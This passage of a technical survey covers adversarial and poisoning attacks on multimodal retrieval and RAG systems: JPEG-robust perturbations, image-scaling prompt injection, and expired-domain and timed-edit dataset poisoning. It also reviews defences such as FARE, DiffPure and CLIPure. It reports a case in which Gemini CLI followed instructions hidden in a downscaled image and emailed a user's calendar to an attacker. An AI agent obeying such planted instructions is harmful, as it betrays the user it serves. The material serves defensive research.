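But an attacker's changes don't have to be independent. If all 16 pixels rise by 8 levels, their average also rises by 8. An attacker who knows that the encoder works at 224 by 224 pixels can optimise a picture of that size and enlarge it to 896 by 896 by repeating every pixel in a 4 by 4 square. Averaging then restores the small picture exactly. Coordinated changes can also survive JPEG. Using the whole budget of 8/255 on a single wave pattern can change its coefficient by 53 to 64, enough to survive even the coarsest rounding at quality 75. This leaves the attacker with fewer patterns to combine in each block.

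### Preparing a picture for processing

The attacker often doesn't know the exact sizes and settings. The usual answer is to optimise the picture over many random transformations at once, which researchers call expectation over transformation. In each round of PGD, the attacker applies several random versions of the processing to the current picture and maximises the average

(1/M) · Σₘ cos( f(tₘ(x)), c )

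where f is the image encoder, c is the target embedding, and t₁ to t_M are the random transformations, such as JPEG at different qualities, resizing to different sizes and slightly shifted crops. A change that works at only one size or quality adds little to the average, so the optimisation favours changes that work across all of them.

JPEG's rounding is flat almost everywhere, like the sign function used to make hash codes, so it gives no useful gradient. Attackers either replace it with a smooth approximation or apply the real rounding and ignore it when computing the gradient.

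Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of preparation in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, using JPEG alone. The table shows how often the wrong label became the altered photo's closest match.

| Encoder | Photo prepared for JPEG | Success without JPEG | Success with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | No | 100% | 5% |
| ImageBind | Yes | 72% | 88% |
| AudioCLIP | No | 100% | 27% |
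| AudioCLIP | Yes | 98% | 94% |

Compression almost stopped the attack on ImageBind when the photos had not been prepared for it. Preparing them restored most of the attack's success but made it work less well on uncompressed photos. Like the team's other tests, this one measured which labels the model matched to the photos, not whether a search would retrieve them from a gallery.

### Compression as a defence

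The idea of using JPEG compression as a defence is about ten years old. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) altered photos with the fast gradient sign method, compressed them at quality 75 and gave them to an image classifier. The classifier classified 58% of the unaltered photos correctly.

| Largest pixel change | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy with JPEG |
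|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG undid much of the smallest alteration and little of the largest. As a control, the team shuffled the positions of the changes JPEG had made to each photo, then added them to the altered photo instead of compressing it. Accuracy at 1/255 was then only 7%. The benefit therefore comes from the particular changes JPEG makes, and an equal amount of random disturbance would not provide it.

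Das and colleagues found that stronger compression helped up to a point, after which the damage from compression caused more errors. In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a newer format that doesn't divide the picture into blocks. Against an iterative attack at 15/255, maximum compression raised accuracy from 1.6% to 22.9% with JPEG and to 51.1% with JPEG2000. But the JPEG2000 files were only about half the size, and when both formats distorted the pictures equally, neither was always better.

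*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) adds other simple defences, such as random crops and cutting the levels per colour from 256 to 8. Even *Shield* (2018), which proposes a JPEG-based defence, recommends combining it with other methods.

As defences, simple transformations need no training, unlike purification by generative models, but they harm ordinary search. In their hub study, Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blurring, flips, and changes of colour, position and perspective. With no attack, these transformations caused an average drop of 14.1% in the share of searches that ranked the right image first. When the team included the same transformations in optimising a universal hub, it still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary hub without the defence.

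That is a large reduction, but 24.6% is still about 6,150 captions, roughly 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub attracted. The study includes no result for an unprepared hub in this test, so the benefit of preparation is unclear. Few upload systems flip photos or change their perspective. Search quality would probably fall by less than 14.1% on a site that only compresses and resizes images, but a prepared attacker would probably have an easier task there.

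Compression seems to weaken attacks with a specific target more than attacks that only cause errors. *MissClick* (2026) describes both kinds of attack on models that locate buttons in screenshots. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur cut the error-causing attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The success rate of the attack aimed at a chosen position fell below 5% on both. Neither attack was designed to withstand this processing. A search attack that tries to rank an image first for a chosen query also has a specific target, so it may be similarly fragile if it isn't designed to withstand processing.

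### Watermarks that survive resizing

In documents, an attacker can also make an alteration last by putting strong changes where readers expect a mark. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) repeat the word "confidential" across a page and optimise only the pixels inside the letters. The letters cover about 8% of the page, and each pixel in them can change by up to half the full scale of pixel values. Volunteers could read all the text on about 98% of the altered pages, compared with 99% of the clean ones.

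The attack makes vision-language models misread the page. The table shows what share of the questions a model had answered correctly on the clean page it got wrong on the altered page, after the page was shrunk to a given maximum side length. "Prepared" means that Han and colleagues optimised the watermark for several sizes. Ordinary watermarks caused models to fail 4% to 11% of these questions.

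| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL, prepared | InternVL2.5 | InternVL2.5, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 97.6% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 69.3% |
| 1,920 pixels | 25.3% | 40.9% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| 1,600 pixels | 19.6% | 22.8% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| 1,280 pixels | 16.6% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

Resizing removed most of the effect on Qwen2.5-VL but little of it on InternVL2.5, so its usefulness as a defence can depend on the model. A likely reason for the difference is that InternVL2.5 always fits the page to a grid of 448-pixel tiles, so an earlier resize changes the model's input less.

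The test used 96 pages saved as lossless PNG files, so it doesn't show what JPEG compression would do. It also measured damage to reading, and using a watermark to make a page rank first for chosen searches would be harder than causing that damage.

### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

Shrinking a picture can also create an attack. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one source pixel for each pixel of the small picture. When it shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels per side, it reads one pixel in 16. An attacker who replaces only those pixels controls the whole small picture, while 94% of the large one stays unchanged. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that most scaling methods also use only a small fraction of the pixels.

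An image-scaling attack would suit search because the attacker only has to know the scaling method and the final size, not the encoder. An advertisement for a watch could become a photo of a red bicycle when the system shrinks it, and any good encoder would then match it to "red bicycle".

The standard remedy is anti-aliasing, which blends nearby pixels before sampling. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that two popular libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, were vulnerable by default, while Pillow was harder to attack. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detecting the attack instead, noting that safer scaling methods can cause compatibility problems in existing systems and may leave traces of the hidden picture.

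These attacks still worked on deployed AI products in 2025. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows written instructions once the system shrinks it. A user uploaded the picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which had permission to use a connected automation service without asking the user. The assistant followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The company also demonstrated the attack on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and Genspark.

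Finding out how each product shrank its pictures took most of the skill. The team uploaded checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different scaling methods distort in recognisable ways. An attacker who can see the model's answers may be able to skip this step. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% across several scaling factors when the attacker keeps adjusting the picture based on the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures.

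The latest version doesn't rely on skipped pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generate textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, with a sentence hidden in the pattern of light and dark. They count a success when a model fails to report the sentence at 512 by 512 pixels but reports it in a smaller copy. The average success rates for four commercial models were:

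| Size of the smaller copy | Success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 by 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.6% |

Encoders such as CLIP work at 224 pixels or more, so this attack mainly threatens systems that embed very small thumbnails. In a separate test, averaging, JPEG compression and blurring left its success rate at 67% to 69%, compared with 68% without them, presumably because the hidden letters are coarse patterns that all three preserve. A check that compared the full-size picture with nine smaller copies, and rejected it if new text appeared, cut the rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. It cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% for pictures adapted to the check, and rejected none of 110 clean pictures.

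Conversely, people can see differences that resizing removes before an image reaches the encoder. If a program averages pairs of pixels, the values 100 and 100 give the same result as 60 and 140. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to build pairs of visibly different pictures that become bit-for-bit identical after a model's resize. Such pairs were possible for 17 of the 20 configurations examined, and averaging over whole areas did not prevent them. Two such pictures would have the same embedding, so no check of the encoder's copy alone could distinguish them.

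Trail of Bits advises operators to limit upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, or at least to show users the resized copy the model receives. In a search system, the people who review uploads should see that copy next to the original.

### Collection from the web

Attackers can sometimes add material to a collection without an upload form, because many collections come from crawling the web. Carlini and colleagues studied two ways to do this with data for training models. Both also apply to search indexes that collect pages and pictures the same way.

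The first route is to buy an expired domain. Large image datasets are often lists of links and captions, and whoever downloads one fetches the pictures from the original sites. Anyone who buys a site's lapsed domain can serve different pictures from the old links. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought some of these domains, served no pictures from them, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

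The buyer controls the picture but not the caption in the list, so this method suits attacks on a search index that need only an altered image. It can also get around human review, because the crawler may later collect a different picture from the one a reviewer approved.

The second route is a timed edit. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and its software copies them in a predictable order, so the team could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker can make a harmful edit just before then, and the snapshot keeps it even if an editor removes it from the live page. The team estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles and for between 1% and 25% of articles in other languages. They made no edits to test this, and limits on editing would probably lower the figures. A knowledge base built from the snapshot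 would keep the edit until someone replaced the snapshot, whereas a live index would drop it at the next crawl.

The team searched two large datasets for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none. They had the original pictures for one of the datasets, and the only suspicious domain there belonged to a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

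The operator can stop swapped pictures by recording a cryptographic hash of each picture at review and checking it at every later download. This check is reliable, but it also rejects pictures that a site has only resized or re-encoded. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one dataset released in 2018, 1.8 million no longer matched their original files, often for this reason. An operator with enough storage can avoid the problem by keeping the reviewed copy of each picture and embedding that.

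Carlini and colleagues suggest countering timed edits by copying articles in random order or by waiting before releasing a snapshot. A five-minute wait would let editors catch 50% of harmful edits, and a one-day wait would let them catch 90%. These figures come from ordinary vandalism, though, and editors are less likely to notice a picture with slightly altered pixels.

### Testing on the real pipeline

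A tester with access to the system can upload the altered picture in the normal way, save every copy the system makes, and compute each copy's cosine similarity with the target query. If the similarity is 0.60 for the uploaded file, 0.57 after the site's JPEG compression and 0.20 for the crop that the encoder receives, cropping stopped the attack, and the next test should use a picture optimised for that crop.

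Without access, the tester can identify the scaling method by uploading patterns like those Trail of Bits used. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) suggests detecting cropping by placing short words or bright marks near each edge and asking the model what it sees. The test should also include a picture with a visible edit, like those Liang and colleagues made for Vis-Poison, because compression leaves such edits intact.

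Some of the best-known results come from tests without an upload stage. Zhang and colleagues put their hubs straight into the gallery in their main tests, and Shereen and colleagues define their attack as adding the optimised page directly to the knowledge base. Their success rates therefore apply to systems that embed the file exactly as the attacker made it. The same files would probably succeed less often on a site that recompresses or resizes uploads, though versions designed to withstand that processing might recover much of the loss.

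The attacks on JD SnapShop and Bing went through live services, as did a test in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* on Titan, Amazon's commercial encoder. The test used the same kind of random search that made hubs without a surrogate, this time to match photos to a wrong label. That label became the closest match for 30% of 50 photos, or 42% when the attacker started from photos altered on public encoders. Without those altered photos, the search took about 21,000 requests per photo, which cost about $1.26 at Amazon's prices. The embeddings Titan returned already reflected its own resizing and cropping, so the attacker didn't have to know how either worked.

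## Making the encoder robust and cleaning its inputs

An operator who doesn't want to rely on compression and resizing has two other options. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the encoder on altered images so that small pixel changes move its embeddings less. This loses some accuracy on unaltered images and gives partial protection, even against attackers with full access to the encoder. Purification processes each image, or its embedding, to remove the alteration before use. It usually reduces accuracy less, but several methods that first looked excellent failed almost completely against attackers who took them into account.

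### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a finished encoder and repeats two steps, much like the adversarial training of hashing networks. The inner step uses PGD to find, for each training image x, the altered version z that does the most damage within the perturbation budget. The outer step adjusts the encoder's parameters θ to reduce that damage:

min over θ of Σₓ max over z of loss(z), with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

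Methods differ mainly in the loss. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), an early method for CLIP, uses labelled photos from ImageNet. It turns each of the 1,000 labels into a short text, such as "a photo of a dog", and uses

L_TeCoA = −log( exp(cos(f(z), g(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(z), g(tₖ))) )

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, t_y is the text for the correct label, and the sum runs over the texts for all the labels. The loss is low when the altered photo still matches its correct label better than it matches the other labels.

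Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this loss. It protects the photo's match only with ImageNet's labels, so training can distort the match with any other text. It also ignores the embedding's length because it uses cosine similarity. Length doesn't affect a ranking by cosine, but a generator such as LLaVA uses the raw embedding and can perform worse when lengths change.

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels or texts. With f₀ for the original encoder, its loss is

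L_FARE = ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

Training therefore pulls the embedding of every altered image towards the one the original encoder gave the clean image. Clean images stay close to their old embeddings too, and that keeps existing text embeddings usable. For any text t,

|cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ (2 / ‖f₀(x)‖) · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it, the image's cosine with any text changes by at most 0.1. Neither method changes the text encoder, but only FARE is designed to keep images in the same position relative to texts outside the training labels. The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

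### What robustness costs

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on 13 image collections that played no part in the fine-tuning. The encoder had to choose the right label for each image, and the attacker had full access to it. These are the average accuracies:

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
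| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE trained at 4/255 gives up 12 points of ordinary accuracy and still gets two-thirds of the images wrong when the attacker uses the same budget. The averages also hide where the losses fall. Without an attack, the accuracies on four of the collections were:

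| Encoder | Everyday objects | Flower species | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 83.3% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 31.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 84.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 26.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 84.7% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 22.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% | 11.8% |

Without an attack, FARE loses no accuracy on everyday objects but a good deal on fine distinctions, probably because these depend on small details that the encoder is trained to ignore. FARE also protects fine distinctions least. Under attack at 4/255, the stronger FARE encoder kept 64.1% accuracy on everyday objects but only 12.7% on cars and 2.6% on aircraft. A shop that sells spare parts would therefore lose more accuracy than a general photo library and get less protection.

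Robustness also depends on the training data and the starting model. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) retrained encoders with both methods on the smaller TinyImageNet collection, starting from a weaker CLIP model. At 4/255, their FARE encoder scored 3.7% under attack and their TeCoA encoder scored 10.0%. An operator therefore can't take the robustness of one FARE encoder as evidence about another.

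Later methods make different trade-offs between accuracy under attack and accuracy without one. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy 23.84 percentage points higher than FARE's under attack and 3.41 points lower without an attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) again uses text to guide training, to address the limits of TeCoA and FARE. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still trains and tests at 1/255 and 2/255, far below the 16/255 used in the hub attacks.

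In a RAG system, a robust encoder can also protect the generator. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, using 25 photos for each. With the original CLIP encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at the smaller perturbation budget of 2/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded at either budget. The attack ran for 10,000 iterations. It was much less successful with 500, so a shorter test would have made every encoder look safer.

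The robust encoders also withstood adversarial images prepared on another model that uses the original CLIP. These images cut the MS COCO captioning score of LLaVA with the original encoder from 115.5 to 25.5, while LLaVA with FARE trained at 2/255 scored 115.9 on them. But the FARE encoders are public, so an attacker who suspects that a site uses one can prepare the image on it.

### LEAF and the text encoder

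The same idea works for text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, introduce LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial fine-tuning), which trains CLIP's text encoder with

L_LEAF = max over S′ of ‖g(S′) − g₀(S)‖²

where S is a caption, g₀ is the original text encoder, and S′ differs from S by at most k inserted, deleted or replaced characters. The training used k = 1.

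PGD doesn't work on characters, so LEAF tries random edits instead. It first tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the resulting encoders were almost equally robust. The search rejects any edit that creates a new English word, because such an edit could turn "stop sign" into "shop sign", and a good encoder should treat those differently.

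Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested text-to-image search on MS COCO with 1,000 queries. The attacker changed one or two characters of each query to move it towards an unrelated text. The robust systems combine LEAF with an image encoder fine-tuned by FARE at 2/255. Each cell shows recall at 1, then recall at 5.

| Model | Encoders | No attack | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
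| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | 49.1% / 73.8% | 37.3% / 62.7% | 30.7% / 52.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Robust | 48.7% / 73.7% | 45.1% / 69.4% | 40.2% / 65.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Original | 58.6% / 81.3% | 47.8% / 72.2% | 39.3% / 63.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Robust | 56.8% / 80.7% | 53.0% / 77.3% | 49.3% / 73.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Original | 60.6% / 82.2% | 47.9% / 72.7% | 37.5% / 61.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Robust | 56.0% / 79.3% | 52.3% / 77.0% | 48.7% / 73.7% |

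The first results column is the best direct evidence of how much robust encoders worsen ordinary search. Recall at 1 fell by 0.4 to 4.7 points. But MS COCO shows everyday scenes, where FARE loses the least performance, so recall would probably fall more on a catalogue of similar products.

This attack alters the query, so it is a poor model of a poisoned gallery. It fits a user trying to get a query past a CLIP-based content filter. LEAF is also unlikely to stop the false captions used against RAG systems, because those attackers write the whole caption. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test RAG or attacks that alter image and text together.

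### Cleaning pixels with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which drowns the alteration in noise and then has a diffusion model remove the noise. The noisy image is

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Suppose α is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common in diffusion models. A change of 8/255 then shrinks to about 0.056, while the noise has a typical size of 0.45, eight times as large. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too little noise leaves the alteration in place and too much destroys the picture's meaning.

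On ImageNet at 4/255, a standard classifier behind DiffPure scored 67.8% without an attack and 40.9% with one. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design scored 64.0% and 37.9%. The attack was adaptive: it computed gradients through the whole cleaning process. But *DiffAttack* (2023) argues that standard automated attacks work badly against diffusion models, because the gradients vanish or explode over the many steps and the randomness makes them noisy. The early scores may therefore have been too high.

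A newer attack, DiffBreak, uses coarse patterns instead of fine ones. The example above suggests why this works. Averaged over a 16-by-16 block of pixels, independent noise shrinks from 0.45 to 0.028, while a change that is the same across the block stays at 0.056. The coarse change is then twice as large as the noise, so the diffusion model may keep it as part of the picture. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant on small photos to 0.0%. The paper's own method, a newer diffusion method also called TARO, kept substantially more accuracy under the same attack, but the test covered only 64 images at a time.

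DiffPure is also slow. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured 2.22 seconds per image on one graphics card, using tiny 32-by-32-pixel images. That is about 6,000 times as long as CLIP takes to classify an image. At that rate, cleaning a gallery of a million images would take nearly 26 days on the same card. But a search system cleans each stored image only once, so a site with 10,000 uploads a day would need about six hours of computing per day. The delay is a bigger problem for photos submitted as queries, because users are waiting for results.

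### Cleaning the embedding

CLIPure corrects the image's embedding rather than its pixels, which is much faster. One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings to move it towards more typical embeddings. The table compares both with DiffPure on small photos from CIFAR-10. The early figures are for attacks at 8/255.

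| Method | Time per image | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Lowest accuracy in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 0.0004 s | 91.1% | below 4% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 0.01 s | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| DiffPure | 2.22 s | 70.6% | 0.0% (variant) |

The first CLIPure scores came from a programming error. A missing setting stopped the gradient from passing through the cleaning steps, so the attacker could not use it. Zhang and colleagues have since published a correction. They attacked CLIPure-Cos with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient, and found it about as vulnerable as undefended CLIP. The gradient of a cosine is always at right angles to the embedding, and the method took ten very large steps, so the embedding swung back and forth and ended close to where it began. The cleaning therefore had almost no effect, which is also why accuracy on clean images stayed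 high.

CLIPure-Diff averaged about 59% accuracy over 13 collections against Square Attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which ignores the cleaning step when computing the gradient. Attackers treat JPEG's rounding the same way. The method may slow down an attacker who can only submit trial images, but not one who has a copy of the encoder.

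In the original results, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy on car photos was 65.9% under attack at 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255, a warning sign that testers can look for. A larger budget includes every change the smaller one allows, so a properly run attack should reduce accuracy at least as much with it. It is equally suspicious when an attack without gradients beats one with full access.

### Counterattacking the image

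Test-time counterattack, or TTC, adds a small perturbation of its own to undo the attacker's. Xing and colleagues noticed that random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, and use this as a signal:

1. Add weak random noise and measure how far the embedding moves, as a share of its length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and stop.
3. Otherwise, use a few rounds of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing no pixel by more than 4/255.
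4. Use a weighted average of the perturbations from all the rounds.

The averages over 16 image collections were:

| Defence | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Averaging over crops and flips | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| FARE with TTC | 49.9% | 33.9% |

TTC seems to beat FARE on both counts, but the comparison favours TTC. The attacker knew the encoder's parameters, and therefore the whole of FARE's defence, but did not know that TTC would alter the image after the attack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks could get round TTC. At 4/255, with more rounds of counterattack, TTC scored 20.6% under attack and 56.0% without.

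TTC needs no training. Each round requires a gradient, so two rounds might take about eight times as much compute as an ordinary embedding, which is still far less than DiffPure. The loss of accuracy on clean images varies. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%.

Several successors try to correct each image by the right amount. *FPT-Noise* (2025) fits its noise to the image and reports a gain of 52.41 percentage points under attack at 1/255 and a loss of 1.12 points without an attack. The attackers were again unaware of the defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) sets the strength of the correction from the image's own response, because the operator can't know the attacker's budget or whether there was an attack at all.

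A comparison in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows that the newest methods perform unevenly across datasets. On ImageNet, the paper's own defence scored 60.7% under attack, compared with 35.8% for TTC. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, it scored only 28.6%, while an older defence, R-TPT, scored 58.3%. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the embedding directly, reports some robustness even to adaptive attacks. Such results are more useful to an operator because an attacker can learn about any published defence.

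### From labels to a gallery

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes classification with CLIP as a kind of retrieval in which the image is the query and the label texts are the collection. A planted image, however, is part of the collection.

Classification accuracy under attack is therefore a weak guide to how well a defence protects search. Suppose an altered photo of a watch has a cosine of 0.26 with "watch" and 0.25 with "red bicycle". A classifier still labels it correctly, which counts as a success for the defence. But if the best genuine picture of a red bicycle scores 0.24, the watch ranks first in a search for "red bicycle". Conversely, a photo of a watch that scores 0.19 for "watch" and 0.20 for "red bicycle" fools the classifier but ranks below every good picture of a red bicycle.

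Adversarial hubs are further still from these tests. TeCoA's training looks for changes that make ImageNet labels win, so it gives no direct protection against a move towards the centre of all captions. FARE is a better fit, because its inner search looks for the largest movement of the embedding in any direction. The inequality for FARE holds for any two embeddings, so it also limits how far an alteration can raise an image's cosine with any target:

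cos(f(z), c) − cos(f₀(x), c) ≤ (2 / ‖f₀(x)‖) · ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖

ImageBind's cosines average about 0.01 for unrelated pairs and 0.31 for genuine ones. The inequality would rule out a rise from the first value to the second only if the alteration moved the image's embedding by less than 15% of its original length. FARE doesn't guarantee this for images outside its training set, but an operator can run PGD on a sample of gallery images and measure the largest movement it finds, without choosing any target queries.

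An attacker on search can also exceed the perturbation budget used to train a robust encoder, using 16/255 or more. Robust encoders keep some of their benefit beyond that training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether altered images could make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. At 16/255, it complied with 24 using the original encoder and 15 using FARE, compared with 13 using FARE and an unaltered image. At 64/255, it complied with 36 using the original encoder and 23 using FARE. They warn that stronger attacks might do better. The PriceBlind attack on shopping assistants also kept most of its success against a robust encoder.

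TTC may work less well on planted images, because its warning sign is based on attacks that cause any wrong label, while a retrieval attack moves the image towards a chosen point. TTC and DiffPure also both add random noise, which a classifier draws afresh every time but a search system draws once before storing the result. An attacker who can watch the rankings could therefore upload the same image repeatedly until one copy ranks highly.

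None of these defences helps against a picture whose visible content is misleading. A robust encoder would still correctly match the edited rooster image from Vis-Poison to a question about roosters.

### Replacing the encoder in a working system

Installing a robust encoder doesn't repair the index, because a planted image keeps its old embedding until the operator computes a new one. The operator therefore needs to re-embed the whole gallery, which requires the stored images and not just their vectors. This takes a modest amount of computation for a CLIP-sized model. The operator also needs to recompute anything derived from the old embeddings, including hash codes, querybank penalties and similarity thresholds.

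With FARE, the operator can keep the text encoder and re-embed the images in stages, because the embeddings of clean images should move only a little. Re-embedding can also help detect altered images. Their embeddings should move much further, because the original encoder placed them near the attacker's target and the new one should place them near the images' real content. An attacker who knows about this check could optimise an image for both encoders.

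Before switching encoders, the operator should compare their recall on real searches, separately for each category and especially where items differ in small details. If the generator also uses the new encoder, its answers need testing too. On a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA's score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255 and 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255.

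Evaluators then have to repeat the security test with images optimised on the new encoder. The attacks should target both single queries and averages of queries, and compute gradients through every cleaning step. If the cleaning is random, each gradient should be averaged over many runs. Adding a gradient-free attack and testing several budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 would expose the kind of error that made CLIPure look safe. Evaluators should report the retrieval success rate in the full gallery at each budget, alongside the recall lost when there is no attack.

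## Screening entries and limiting what a retrieved one can do

Robust encoders and purification address adversarial pixel changes, so they don't help against a false caption or an edited photo. An operator can try to stop any poisoned entry when it arrives, when the retriever ranks it, or when the generator processes it.

### When an entry arrives

Provenance is a record of who supplied an entry, when, and from where. It lets an operator delete everything from an account caught planting false entries, or limit how many results may come from one account, though it can't show whether a picture is true. If that limit is one, an attacker who plants five entries for one question, as in *Poisoned-MRAG*, needs five accounts. Upload limits hinder attackers who need many entries or many trial versions of a photo. Provenance records and upload limits do little against a single well-made entry from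 a new account. None of the defence tests described below includes either measure, so the case for them rests on how the attacks work.

A system can also compute the cosine similarity between an image and its caption and reject pairs that score too low. Edemacu and Shokri chose their false captions to pass this check, and those captions' scores largely overlapped with the scores of genuine ones. A caption that names the right singer but describes the wrong earrings still matches most of the photo. Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing captions with particular regions of the image, but they didn't test this.

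The check may do better against altered pixels. Moving a watch photo's embedding towards "red bicycle" usually moves it away from an accurate caption such as "steel wristwatch". The check can detect this only if it uses the retriever's own encoder or a similar one, because a very different encoder would probably still match the photo to the accurate caption.

Forgery detectors look for traces of editing. Liang and colleagues ran one called TruFor on 180 of their edited pictures, and it blocked seven (3.9%). Their average score was 0.11, far below the default threshold of 0.5. One likely reason is that an image-editing model redraws the whole picture, which may leave no clear border between edited and original parts. A lower threshold would catch more edits, but the test doesn't show how many genuine photos it would reject.

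They also had GPT-5.4 write a caption for each picture, then searched the caption for hidden instructions and checked its claims against the web. This blocked 41 of the 180 pictures (22.8%). It blocked every PoisonedEye entry in the sample, because the text in those entries contains instructions for the generator. It did much worse on edited pictures, because a general caption often leaves out the edited detail.

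### Changing the retriever without retraining it

In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) freeze the encoder's parameters and add soft prompts, learned vectors that the encoder processes alongside the image or text. Each layer has its own soft prompts and discards them before the next layer. In a 12-layer encoder, the first four layers get one vector each, the next four get two, and the last four get four, because the matching of images with texts happens mostly in the later layers. The vectors increase the parameter count by less than 1%.

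Training resembles adversarial fine-tuning. In each step, an automated attacker picks the misleading text that ranks highest for a question, then runs 20 rounds of PGD on the accompanying image with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The soft prompts then change to reduce

L = L_rank + 0.5 · L_reverse + L_anchor

L_rank is a contrastive loss that pulls the question towards a genuine entry and away from the new poisoned ones. L_reverse matches entries back to questions, which discourages hubs. L_anchor penalises the squared distance between the old and new embeddings of clean questions and entries, much as FARE does for images.

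Liu and colleagues compared DSPrompt with reranking by image-text consistency. For this they used RoCLIP, a method originally designed for training encoders on poisoned data. RoCLIP matches each retrieved image with the most similar text in the database, which can separate a planted image from its false text. The attacker can adapt by also moving the image towards that text, using the loss

(1 − β) · ‖F(q) − F(d)‖² + β · ‖f(x) − g(t)‖²

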